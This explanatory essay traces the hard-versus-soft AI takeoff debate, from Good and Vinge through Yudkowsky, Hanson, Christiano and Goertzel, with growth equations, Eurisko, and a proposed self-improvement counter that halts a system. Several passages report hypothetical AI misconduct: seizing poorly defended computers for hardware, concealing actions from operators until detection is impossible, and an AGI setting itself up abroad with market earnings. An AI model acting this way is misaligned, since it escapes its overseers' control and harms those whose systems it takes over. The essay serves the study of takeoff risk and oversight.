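# Hard takeoff versus gradual capability growth: what a sudden rise in an AI system's knowledge would and would not indicate

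## What "hard takeoff" means

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an AI system of roughly human ability repeatedly improves itself, using each gain to make the next, and ends up far beyond human level before people have time to respond. Most estimates of how long this would take range from minutes to months, though some early writers allowed years. A soft takeoff reaches the same level over years or decades, which leaves people time to watch and make corrections. Both terms spread around 2000 among a fairly small circle of writers on mailing lists and at conferences, but the idea behind them is about forty years older.

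### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

The statistician Irving John Good described the core idea of a hard takeoff in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good (1959) remarked that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He discussed the subject at length in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In his account, ultraintelligent machines would then design all later machines.

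Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

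This argument does not specify how fast the explosion would happen. If each generation of machines needs ten years of laboratory work and factory building, the explosion will be slow. The argument also starts from a machine that already far surpasses every human, and does not explain how a human-level machine would reach that level.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working, and described it as an "exponential runaway" that might happen in the blink of an eye. He quoted Good's passage, including its proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing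 consequences. Vinge also expected the event to surprise even the researchers who triggered it. He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic and that the team had only been tweaking some parameters. If Vinge is right, a project could not rely on its own expectations for a warning and would need some kind of instrument to detect the change.

Good's machine designs a successor, but by the early 2000s the discussion had moved to a program that rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called such a program a seed AI. In a glossary posted to a mailing list as *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it as an AI designed for recursive self-improvement, meaning one round of improvement followed by another at the new, higher level of intelligence. The idea appeals to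 builders because they don't have to construct a superintelligence directly. They only need to reach some bounded level of intelligence, after which the AI can keep improving its own source code.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, warned that a project cannot bootstrap from an unintelligent core. While the AI is still weak, he wrote, it can improve only small parts of itself, and the human programmers do nearly all the important work.

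The definition that fits this picture best comes from Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente and took part in the same mailing-list discussions. In a May essay on the morality of future AI systems, Goertzel (2002) described a hard takeoff as a projected event in which a roughly human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence, ability that extends beyond any single narrow domain) turns some of its attention to modifying its own code to make itself more intelligent. In theory, its intelligence then increases exponentially. He added that nobody could estimate the exponent, and that self-modification might run into unforeseen limits. He reported that people who found a hard takeoff plausible had intuitive estimates of its length ranging from minutes or hours to years.

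Much of that enormous range comes from the unknown exponent. Exponential growth only means that a quantity keeps doubling at a fixed interval, which can be any length. An ability that doubles every hour becomes about 17 million times larger in a day, after 24 doublings, while one that doubles every two years takes 48 years to grow as much. In 2002 there was no real system to measure, so people had only intuition to choose between these rates.

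### Hard and soft

In his conference notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, so gradual that people might argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, or with the kind that come before an avalanche or an earthquake. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but found it very difficult to be at all optimistic about a hard one because so abrupt an event would probably be beyond rational planning. In one of his scenarios, a hard takeoff starts as a side effect of some random, innocent experiment.

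Writers have never agreed on the boundary between hard and soft takeoff. The community site LessWrong defines a hard takeoff as taking minutes, days or months and a soft one as taking years or decades. Yudkowsky's glossary gives hours or weeks for a hard takeoff, "rather than months or decades". An eight-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but not by the glossary's. Some of the believers Goertzel had in mind would call a three-year takeoff hard, while Vinge would call it soft. It probably isn't worth trying to settle on a number. The writers who worried about hard takeoff were all concerned about human reaction time, and a rise is hard in the sense that matters if it happens too fast for people to notice it, understand it and step in.

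Yudkowsky (2001) had also given a different definition, with no duration in it, in *Milestones for GISAI* in August, four months before the glossary. There, "hard takeoff" means the AI has begun climbing a self-improvement curve that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until it has passed human intelligence by a wide margin. He stressed that the phrase does not refer to the moment when an AI starts modifying its own code. He also guessed that the climb would begin well before the AI was equal to a human, whereas Goertzel's version starts at about human level. Read literally, the August definition would include a twenty-year takeoff, which the December definition would rule out.

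### Speed, discontinuity and self-feeding growth

So the same author, within one year, defined the term once by its mechanism and once by its speed. Later writers often add a further idea, that the rise would break with whatever trend came before it. These are separate properties:

- **Speed** is how much time the rise takes.
- **Discontinuity** is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. It concerns the shape of the growth.
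- **Self-feeding growth** is growth in which each gain makes the next gain easier or faster. It concerns the cause.

Computer hardware has improved quickly but without sudden jumps. Vinge noted in 1993 that its progress had followed an amazingly steady curve for decades. Yudkowsky compared its speed with that of human evolution. Over the roughly five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, cranial capacity tripled relative to body size, and the prefrontal part of the brain grew to twice the volume expected of a primate with a brain as large as ours. Yudkowsky multiplied the two to get a sixfold increase in prefrontal capacity relative to other primates. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. This is far faster than evolution, but a few years of data would have been enough to predict the next point on the curve.

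The same combination appears in the later debate about AI, where "slow" can mean very fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, has compared it to the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, according to the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers a testable prediction from his side of the argument, that economic output will double in four years before it ever doubles in one. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Growth in Christiano's gradual scenario would be much faster than that, but there would be a recognisable build-up.

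For a jump that does not feed on itself, suppose an AI project gets an impressive result, attracts new funding and buys a much larger computer cluster. Yudkowsky thought the AI might in this way absorb hundreds of times as much computing power. Whatever the project was plotting would leap far above its trend line in a day. The next day it would be flat again, because owning the chips does not by itself produce more chips. (If the better results bring in still more money there is a loop after all, but it runs through the investors and takes as long as they do.)

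Software can modify itself extensively without a takeoff. An optimizing compiler rewrites other programs to run faster without changing what they compute. It may find many improvements in one pass, but then, as Yudkowsky pointed out, it has exhausted the opportunities it can detect. If someone ran the compiler on its own source code, it would make thousands of changes and come out faster, but it would still look for exactly the same kinds of improvement as before.

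Growth can also feed on itself and still be slow. Human culture has grown roughly exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, but this has taken tens of thousands of years, with brains that hardly changed. Yudkowsky called this a weakly self-improving process, in which the improver (here the human brain) stays constant while the knowledge it works on builds on itself. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. He meant seed AI to be strongly self-improving, but cautioned that the growth of culture doesn't guarantee that a seed AI would grow even exponentially in its early stages, nor does it limit the AI to exponential growth later.

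This matters for anyone trying to detect a takeoff by tracking a system's knowledge. A weakly self-improving system could accumulate knowledge at an accelerating rate, through real feedback, without any improvement in the machinery that does its thinking.

Some people did argue that self-feeding growth and discontinuity must occur together. *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a post to the Extropians mailing list, predicted that a seed AI's path would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". It argued that progress would be either very easy or very hard, because each added bit of intelligence either adds enough efficiency to keep the improvement going or doesn't. That may be right, but it is a prediction about the returns to self-improvement, which growth equations can state more exactly, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of the words. A process that only just sustains itself could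 rise quite smoothly.

### Knowledge, capability and performance

People are similarly confused about what is supposed to be rising. For example, a student might sit a chemistry exam every month and usually get about 60 per cent.

Suppose a chemistry student memorises the properties of forty more elements over a holiday. Her knowledge has grown, but she may be no better at solving a type of problem she has never met. Over another holiday she learns how to work out what an unfamiliar reaction will produce. This raises her capability, meaning what she can do under good conditions, although she has learned few new facts. Then one month she scores 85 on an exam because she slept well, the paper happened to cover topics she had just revised, and the examiner allowed an extra half hour. Her performance, meaning her result on that occasion, has jumped, but her knowledge and capability may not have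 changed, and the next month she scores 60 again.

These influence one another. The facts about the elements will help with some problems, and a student who reasons better will learn new facts faster. But none of them reliably indicates another. Yudkowsky made this point about knowledge and intelligence in his 2002 paper. Philosophers sometimes define knowledge as patterns in the mind that map onto external reality, and he objected that matching reality isn't useful in itself. Intelligence also requires predicting what will happen, choosing between possible futures, and reasoning backward from a desired outcome to the actions that would achieve it.

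The gaps between knowledge, ability and test scores can be wider for a machine than for the student. An engineer can load a million facts into a program in an hour. A better search algorithm can make the program more capable without adding any facts. More computing time, better tools or easier test questions can raise its score without any change to the program.

A claim of hard takeoff is a claim about capability that feeds its own growth. Capability is hard to observe directly, so people in the early 2000s proposed measures that tracked things easier to add up. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, suggested a running count of the AI's self-improvements. Another candidate, for a system that records the strength of each belief as a number, is the sum of those numbers.

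Suppose the builders of a seed AI find one morning that their measure of its knowledge has risen sharply overnight. The system may have only absorbed more facts, or it may have become more capable. The rise could also reflect chance variation in its performance, a boost that won't recur, or the start of a process in which the system uses each gain to make further gains.

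## Why growth might be sudden or gradual

A self-improving system will grow quickly if a lot of good work goes into improving it, and slowly if the next improvement is hard to find. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then worked at Oxford, turned this into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, covers this chapter. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It includes the programmers' work, the results they borrow from the rest of the field, and any work the system does on itself. Recalcitrance is roughly how much effort each further gain takes. If a team doubles its effective effort, the system improves twice as fast, unless each gain also starts to take twice as much effort, in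 which case the rate stays the same.

Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs (decades or centuries), moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes, hours or days). In his formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). This is close to a definition, and it predicts a particular speed only once someone specifies how both quantities change as the system gets more capable. While people do nearly all the work of improving the system, optimization power depends mostly on hiring and budgets. If the system comes to do most of that work itself, optimization power will rise with its capability, and how suddenly it improves will depend on whether recalcitrance rises just as fast.

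### The growth equation

The simplest way to specify this is with one equation:

dI/dt = k × I^p

Here I is the system's capability, dI/dt is how fast it rises, k sets the overall pace, and p is how strongly present capability affects further growth. The equation follows from Bostrom's formula if optimization power and recalcitrance are both proportional to powers of I. When optimization power is proportional to I, p is 1 if recalcitrance is constant, 0.5 if recalcitrance is proportional to the square root of I, and 1.5 if it is inversely proportional to the square root of I.

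When p is between 0 and 1, the system improves faster and faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, so the curve becomes infinite on a definite date. Hardly anyone thinks a real system would do this, so the equation must stop describing the system before that date.

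If I and k are both 1 at the start, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Telling the curves apart at time 0.2 means distinguishing 1.21 from 1.22 and 1.23, and few measures of an AI system's capability are accurate to within 1 per cent. In practice it's even harder, because nobody knows k in advance. If k is 1.11, the slowest curve (p = 0.5) also reaches 1.23 at time 0.2, so even a perfect reading could not distinguish it from the fastest. By time 1 the curves are clearly different, but half the time on the fastest one has passed. If the unit is a year, a team that waits until time 1 has a year left on that curve, and one that waits until capability has risen a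 hundredfold has about ten weeks.

How long a takeoff lasts depends on the unit of time as well as the exponent. In this example, a thousandfold rise takes about 61 units of time with p = 0.5, 6.9 with p = 1 and 1.9 with p = 1.5. If the unit is a day, even the slowest curve takes only two months, which is a hard takeoff by LessWrong's definition, but if the unit is a decade, even the fastest takes 19 years.

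### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in a series of blog posts, with a few contributions from others. The posts later appeared as a book. Yudkowsky's main contribution was a list of ways steady effort can produce abrupt results.

Yudkowsky called the simplest of these a cascade, in which one advance makes a different one possible. Farming tied people to one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. Farm surpluses also supported cities and specialists. He guessed that something similar had happened in human evolution, where modelling other minds might have led to better self-modelling, then to language and politics. Such a chain would look like a jump in the fossil record even if natural selection never sped up.

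A cycle is a more regular version, in which the output of a process becomes its input. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and keeps growing if it causes more than one. Fermi calculated that this average would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. When the team ran the reactor at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which multiplied it by about 16,000. At 0.9994 the reaction would have faded away, so adding layer 57 had a very different effect from adding layer 56.

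Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He thought the most important insight for an AI would be understanding AI theory as well as human researchers do. A system that can only edit its own source code is limited to the kinds of change it already understands, whereas one that could rewrite a standard AI textbook could find new kinds. He expected this understanding to come at around human level and to cause another jump, but admitted that he was relying on intuition.

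He also thought that an AI might suddenly acquire far more computing power. Suppose an AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over many poorly defended computers on the internet, or sells a profitable service and rents more machines, and ends up with 10,000 times as much hardware. Even if this only makes it ten times as fast at finding improvements, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement would also have a bigger effect because it runs on the larger hardware. A one-time gain in hardware could therefore make self-improvement self-sustaining when it wasn't before.

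A related idea is the hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that no software can yet use well. Processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second. If researchers found the right algorithm, high-quality thinking might immediately run at computer speed. The overhang is also a reason to expect a later takeoff to be faster. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg described a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, arguing that an early AI singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. If the software arrives while adequate hardware is still scarce, progress has to wait for more hardware, but decades later that hardware will be cheap and plentiful.

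A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* identified a gap in the overhang argument. If slightly weaker systems could use the spare computing power or data, their builders would already have used it, leaving little for the first human-level system. The argument therefore has to assume a sudden change in the ability to use these resources, when a sudden change is what it was supposed to explain. A human-level AI might earn or steal new resources, but the reader thought this would matter much more to nine people in a basement than to a well-funded government project.

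### The keyhole

Recursion was the most important item on Yudkowsky's list. He compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets exponential growth. This matched his earlier distinction between weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays constant, and strong self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own thinking. He expected the process either to run out of improvements quickly or to "go FOOM", the debate's term for extremely rapid self-improvement. A takeoff on a human timescale would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

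Yudkowsky also said he didn't believe anyone could predict the path of a hard takeoff quantitatively. A reader named Phil replied that Yudkowsky then couldn't claim it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that these are different problems, because you can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. Processes can run at an enormous range of speeds, and people can comfortably follow only a small part of that range.

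This is a reasonable answer if nothing connects the AI's speed to human speed. Phil argued that the two are connected, because people will do all the work on the AI for what may be many years, and even afterwards it will depend on the human economy for parts. It therefore starts out inside the keyhole. The bond equation doesn't determine how quickly it leaves, since an exponential can have any growth rate.

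In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to put the argument on firmer ground. He complained that hardly anyone had dealt formally with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability a system gets from using its present ability to improve itself. The growth equation represents these returns as p. He hoped to use history to put limits on them. For example, natural selection produced human intelligence with a brain only a few times larger than that of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which should have been impossible if each step up in intelligence needed exponentially more brain tissue. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because natural selection was also improving the organisation of the brain during those millions of years, and it's hard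 to tell how much of the gain came from size.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson described human history as a series of exponential growth phases, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, and thought that growth had become about a hundred times faster with the arrival of farming. Another such acceleration would fit his account, but he found it hard to accept a local explosion, in which one machine built by one project races ahead of everyone else in the world.

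He reasoned partly from his definition of intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. On this definition, a huge gain in intelligence requires improvement at a great many tasks. He thought it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all of them, but much less plausible that a single small project would find all the necessary improvements by itself.

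Hanson also replied to the argument from insight. He agreed that some insights help with an enormous range of problems, but thought the sizes of insights probably follow something like a power law, with many small and very few large. If so, a project would need an exceptionally lucky discovery to get far ahead. Progress would normally come from thousands of small advances across many organisations and would look fairly smooth in total.

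Yudkowsky answered that a group of minds may be a poor substitute for a single larger one, noting that four chimpanzees together cannot think as well as one human. A thousand scientists can together read every paper in their field, but they can share what they learn only by talking and writing, whereas one mind that had read everything could connect the results directly.

They also disagreed about what kind of evidence to use. Yudkowsky claimed that economists treated innovation as something that arrives from outside their models. Hanson referred him to endogenous growth theory, which tries to explain where innovation comes from, and Yudkowsky added a correction to his post. Another reader objected that none of these economic models was detailed enough to do for AI what Fermi's calculation did for uranium. Hanson conceded the comparison with nuclear physics, but said that growth theory was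 at least as well thought out and as disciplined by contact with reality as Yudkowsky's theories. That seems fair, but it's a low standard, because both men were extrapolating from processes in which no machine improved itself.

### Slightly worse systems first

Christiano argued for gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one could, so the world would already be changing very fast when the better one arrived. He pointed out that this "slow" takeoff implies a larger effect at an earlier stage, because less capable systems already matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the argument in 2021, beginning with Yudkowsky's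 commentary on the essay.

Past technologies give some support to the view that growth will be gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* shows the history of British GDP, in which even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve, and many individual technologies have similar histories. If AI follows the same pattern, the enormous scale of the change will become obvious before the situation is desperate. People could test how systems slightly below human level behave, and governments would have time to get involved, even if clumsily.

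Human evolution is an awkward case for Christiano's argument that growth will be gradual. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He replied that evolution selects for reproductive success, not usefulness. Reproductive success tends to change smoothly under selection, while everything else can change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve much more smoothly.

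Yudkowsky did not deny that every breakthrough has precursors. Fermi's reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining. But he pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, added fairly little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go performance. So playing strength could jump even while the underlying techniques improved gradually.

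His more worrying example was concealment. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. A small, steady improvement in its ability to hide could therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour. The operators would see nothing wrong beforehand, and might even be pleased with how well it avoided things they disapproved of.

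These examples show that smooth progress in a technology can have sudden effects. They do not show that AI capabilities will jump, and Yudkowsky presented some of them only as possibilities that Christiano had not ruled out. Go may also be a special case. Before AlphaGo, few organisations had much reason to spend heavily on it, so a well-funded team could get far ahead. Christiano's argument is strongest where many rich competitors are already trying to improve the same measure, since each will take any profitable step as soon as it is available. It is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to sell, such as concealment.

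They also disagreed about what people would see beforehand. Christiano expected a visible boom first, in which world output would double within four years. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly ended it. He argued that regulation and reluctance would delay the use of earlier systems, and that designing a vaccine in an hour would make little difference because the design already takes only a day and approval takes most of the time. Economic statistics would give useful warning if Christiano is right, but not if Yudkowsky is.

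### Goertzel's later view

Goertzel, who had defined the hard takeoff in 2002, came to expect something slower. In *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (2011), he wrote that existing trends suggested a technological Singularity around 2040 to 2060, meaning a period when important technologies change too fast for an individual human mind to follow even in general terms. This date is extrapolated from existing trends, so it doesn't show how quickly a human-level system would improve itself.

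In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2012) defined the explosion as starting with the first human-level AGI that understands its own design, which excludes the years of work leading up to it. This removes a common source of disagreement, since a project could take thirty years to reach that point and a rapid explosion could still follow. They considered possible bottlenecks, including investment, the time needed for experiments, software complexity and hardware supply, and argued that none of them would be a major obstacle.

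A LessWrong post about the chapter objected that it hardly dealt with software complexity. The computation needed for some problems appears to grow explosively with their size, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only slightly larger ones. If designing better hardware depends on such problems, recalcitrance will rise steeply and much greater ability will bring only small further gains. A commentary published with the chapter accepted that development was probable, but called an explosion to 100 times human intelligence in a short, undefined time "quite a stretch".

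In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel (2014) predicted that a takeoff from slightly below human level to massively above it would last a few years. He thought an intelligence explosion was probable but called a five-minute takeoff pretty unlikely. He expected people and institutions to take part in the process. An AGI could make money on financial markets, use it to establish itself in a friendly country and pay people to help with its research. It might not need such a plan, since governments and companies would be eager to use any system that was good at something valuable.

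He also agreed with critics who thought that someone would notice a much faster takeoff, because the system would be ordering hardware, using the network in unusual ways or showing strange patterns of memory use. A commenter on his post doubted this, because researchers leave their systems running for months and go home at night, and a small change in a memory graph could be routine housekeeping. A team that stopped the machine at every oddity would be safer but wouldn't get much done. The team might also want the takeoff to happen.

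### Feedback that takes time

The equation used so far treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. Real AI development goes in rounds. Researchers design a system, train it, test it and then use it to help design another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines the effect of including in the mathematics the time each round takes, which it calls the generation time.

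If each generation takes a fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, because a finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. Suppose the fast system from the table, with p = 1.5, can use its gains only once per unit of time. Starting at 1, its capability reaches 2 after one round, 4.8 after two, 15 after three, 76 after four and about 740 after five. In the continuous version, it would have become infinite at time 2. The delayed version still grows faster than any exponential, because the factor by which it multiplies each round keeps rising.

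A system that improves in rounds can reach infinite capability in finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The size of each gain matters much less than how fast the rounds shorten. Adding the same small amount each round is sufficient if they shorten fast enough, and no gain is large enough if they don't.

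Generation time seems unlikely to shrink to zero in practice. An AI agent might rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this would probably stop helping soon if the underlying model stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes a likely path with several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as improvements run out.

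This makes a literal singularity less likely, but it may not make a dangerous takeoff any less likely. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, people would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### What each side has to assume

The same paper uses a model from economics to give the exponent a more concrete meaning. In the model, AI systems do the research, and progress means getting more work out of the same computers. The exponent is 1 + λ − β. λ measures how well research scales when more workers do it at once. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. If β rises to 0.8, the exponent falls to 0.8.

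Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion from feedback alone requires returns to stay high across a wide range of capability, and rounds of improvement to be too short for people to respond between them. High returns for a few months would only produce a burst. To leave the rest of the world behind, a project must also keep most of its gains to itself, the premise Hanson rejected. Yudkowsky's arguments from cascades and insight can work with weaker feedback, but they require a threshold in the design of minds where a small change brings a large increase in general ability.

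Christiano expects AI to speed up the economy enormously, and his position does not depend on low returns and is compatible with an exponent above 1. It requires partly capable systems to be nearly as useful as the better ones that follow, and people to put them to work promptly. Hanson's position requires useful discoveries to be mostly small and to spread easily between competitors. By contrast, a prediction of no explosion at all requires strongly diminishing returns, or a bottleneck such as slow experiments that extra intelligence can't remove.

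In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that there is not enough support for the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, even in the leading philosophical defences of that claim. This seems right about the older arguments, which mostly relied on analogies with evolution, nuclear reactors or economic history. His argument does not show that growth will be gradual, because Christiano's and Hanson's premises also rely on history. Researchers have since begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own development, but even good measurements would leave part of the question open.

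### Why local measurements cannot settle it

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether capability eventually becomes infinite depends on the returns at every level of capability, including levels not yet reached. High returns over the observed range are some evidence that it will, but they can't confirm it, and low returns can't rule it out. For example, suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Fitting the simple equation to these figures would give an exponent above 1, and so a date on which capability becomes infinite. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which reaches about 1,300 times the starting level after a year and never becomes infinite.

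Whether growth looks sudden or gradual also depends on the measure used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is obviously the natural one.

A measure can even become infinite after a small improvement. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI system's success rate at a routine task rises from 99 to 100 per cent, its average time between failures becomes infinite, though it has only stopped making a rare mistake. It might still be unable to learn a new skill or solve a harder problem.

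## Counting self-improvements as a takeoff alarm

An alarm that counts self-improvements only works on a system whose improvements are separate changes that can be counted. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed such an alarm for a hypothetical, primitive self-improving AI modelled on Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976. Eurisko stored its knowledge, including most of its own working methods, as separate labelled entries, so a programmer could log each new or altered entry as an event.

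### What Eurisko did

Eurisko grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician), which started with 115 concepts from set theory and combined and altered them to make new ones. AM reached arithmetic and prime numbers this way but then found little more of value. The journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent after AM's first 200 discoveries. Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try next. He had written them for sets, and they were much less useful for numbers.

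Lenat therefore designed Eurisko to work on its heuristics as well. *EURISKO* (1983) describes each heuristic as the same kind of entry as a mathematical concept, with labelled slots for its parts and a "Worth" score between 0 and 1,000. One heuristic could examine another, generalise it or write a new one. Eurisko once broadened a heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it never was, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, two of which lasted.

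Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules, and the program ran simulated battles, looked for differences between winning and losing fleets, and turned them into design rules. It began with twenty large ships and ended with 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a new design won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

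Its record in mathematics was weaker. In about 500 hours of running, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. It found about one valuable heuristic every 45 hours, and Lenat reported that none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko could also edit its own code, and it sometimes made itself faster by replacing one test with a quicker one, but most such changes were useless or introduced bugs. Its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled its overall operation always caused bugs.

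Eurisko never took off. The organisers of the Traveller tournament said they would discontinue it if Eurisko won a third time, so Lenat withdrew the program. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no automated super-mathematicians had followed. Yudkowsky later argued that Eurisko lacked what he called insight, and so gained little from access to its own heuristics.

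Other researchers could not check much of this, because Lenat kept the code private. In the LessWrong discussion *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, some commenters doubted that the program had ever worked as advertised. Its code turned up in public archives in 2023, and a programmer had it running again the following year. The tournament wins are less doubtful than the program's other reported discoveries, because they took place in front of opponents who had good reason to object.

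### Why Yudkowsky chose it

Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a real but tiny risk when he first switched Eurisko on. Nobody had ever run such a program before, so nobody could have known that it wouldn't take off, even though the idea seemed absurd by 2001. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the probability at three in a million before the first test, and they still wrote a full paper of calculations on the question. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had worried about Eurisko at all. If it had taken off, no feature of its design could have influenced what happened next.

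The physicists could calculate their answer, but nobody could do that for a program like Eurisko, so the next best option was to monitor it while it ran.

If a project saw a takeoff starting, Yudkowsky wanted it to be able to hold the takeoff back for a while so that the programmers could catch up. He called this a controlled ascent, and summed it up as "Slow down and ask for directions." He thought projects would need it because a takeoff becomes possible once a system has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither condition depends on the programmers' progress on the system's goals, so both might be met when that work was only half finished. An advanced AI would have to accept the reasons for a pause, since it might otherwise notice the interruption and treat it as a fault. For a primitive AI, he thought a few lines of ordinary code, triggered by the improvements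 counter, would be enough.

### How the counter works

The counter goes up by one whenever the system creates a heuristic, improves one, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. In Yudkowsky's example, the system makes 1,000 improvements on an average day. The programmers get a small preliminary alert at 10,000, and the main alarm goes off at 50,000 within 24 hours. The system then stops trying to improve itself. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

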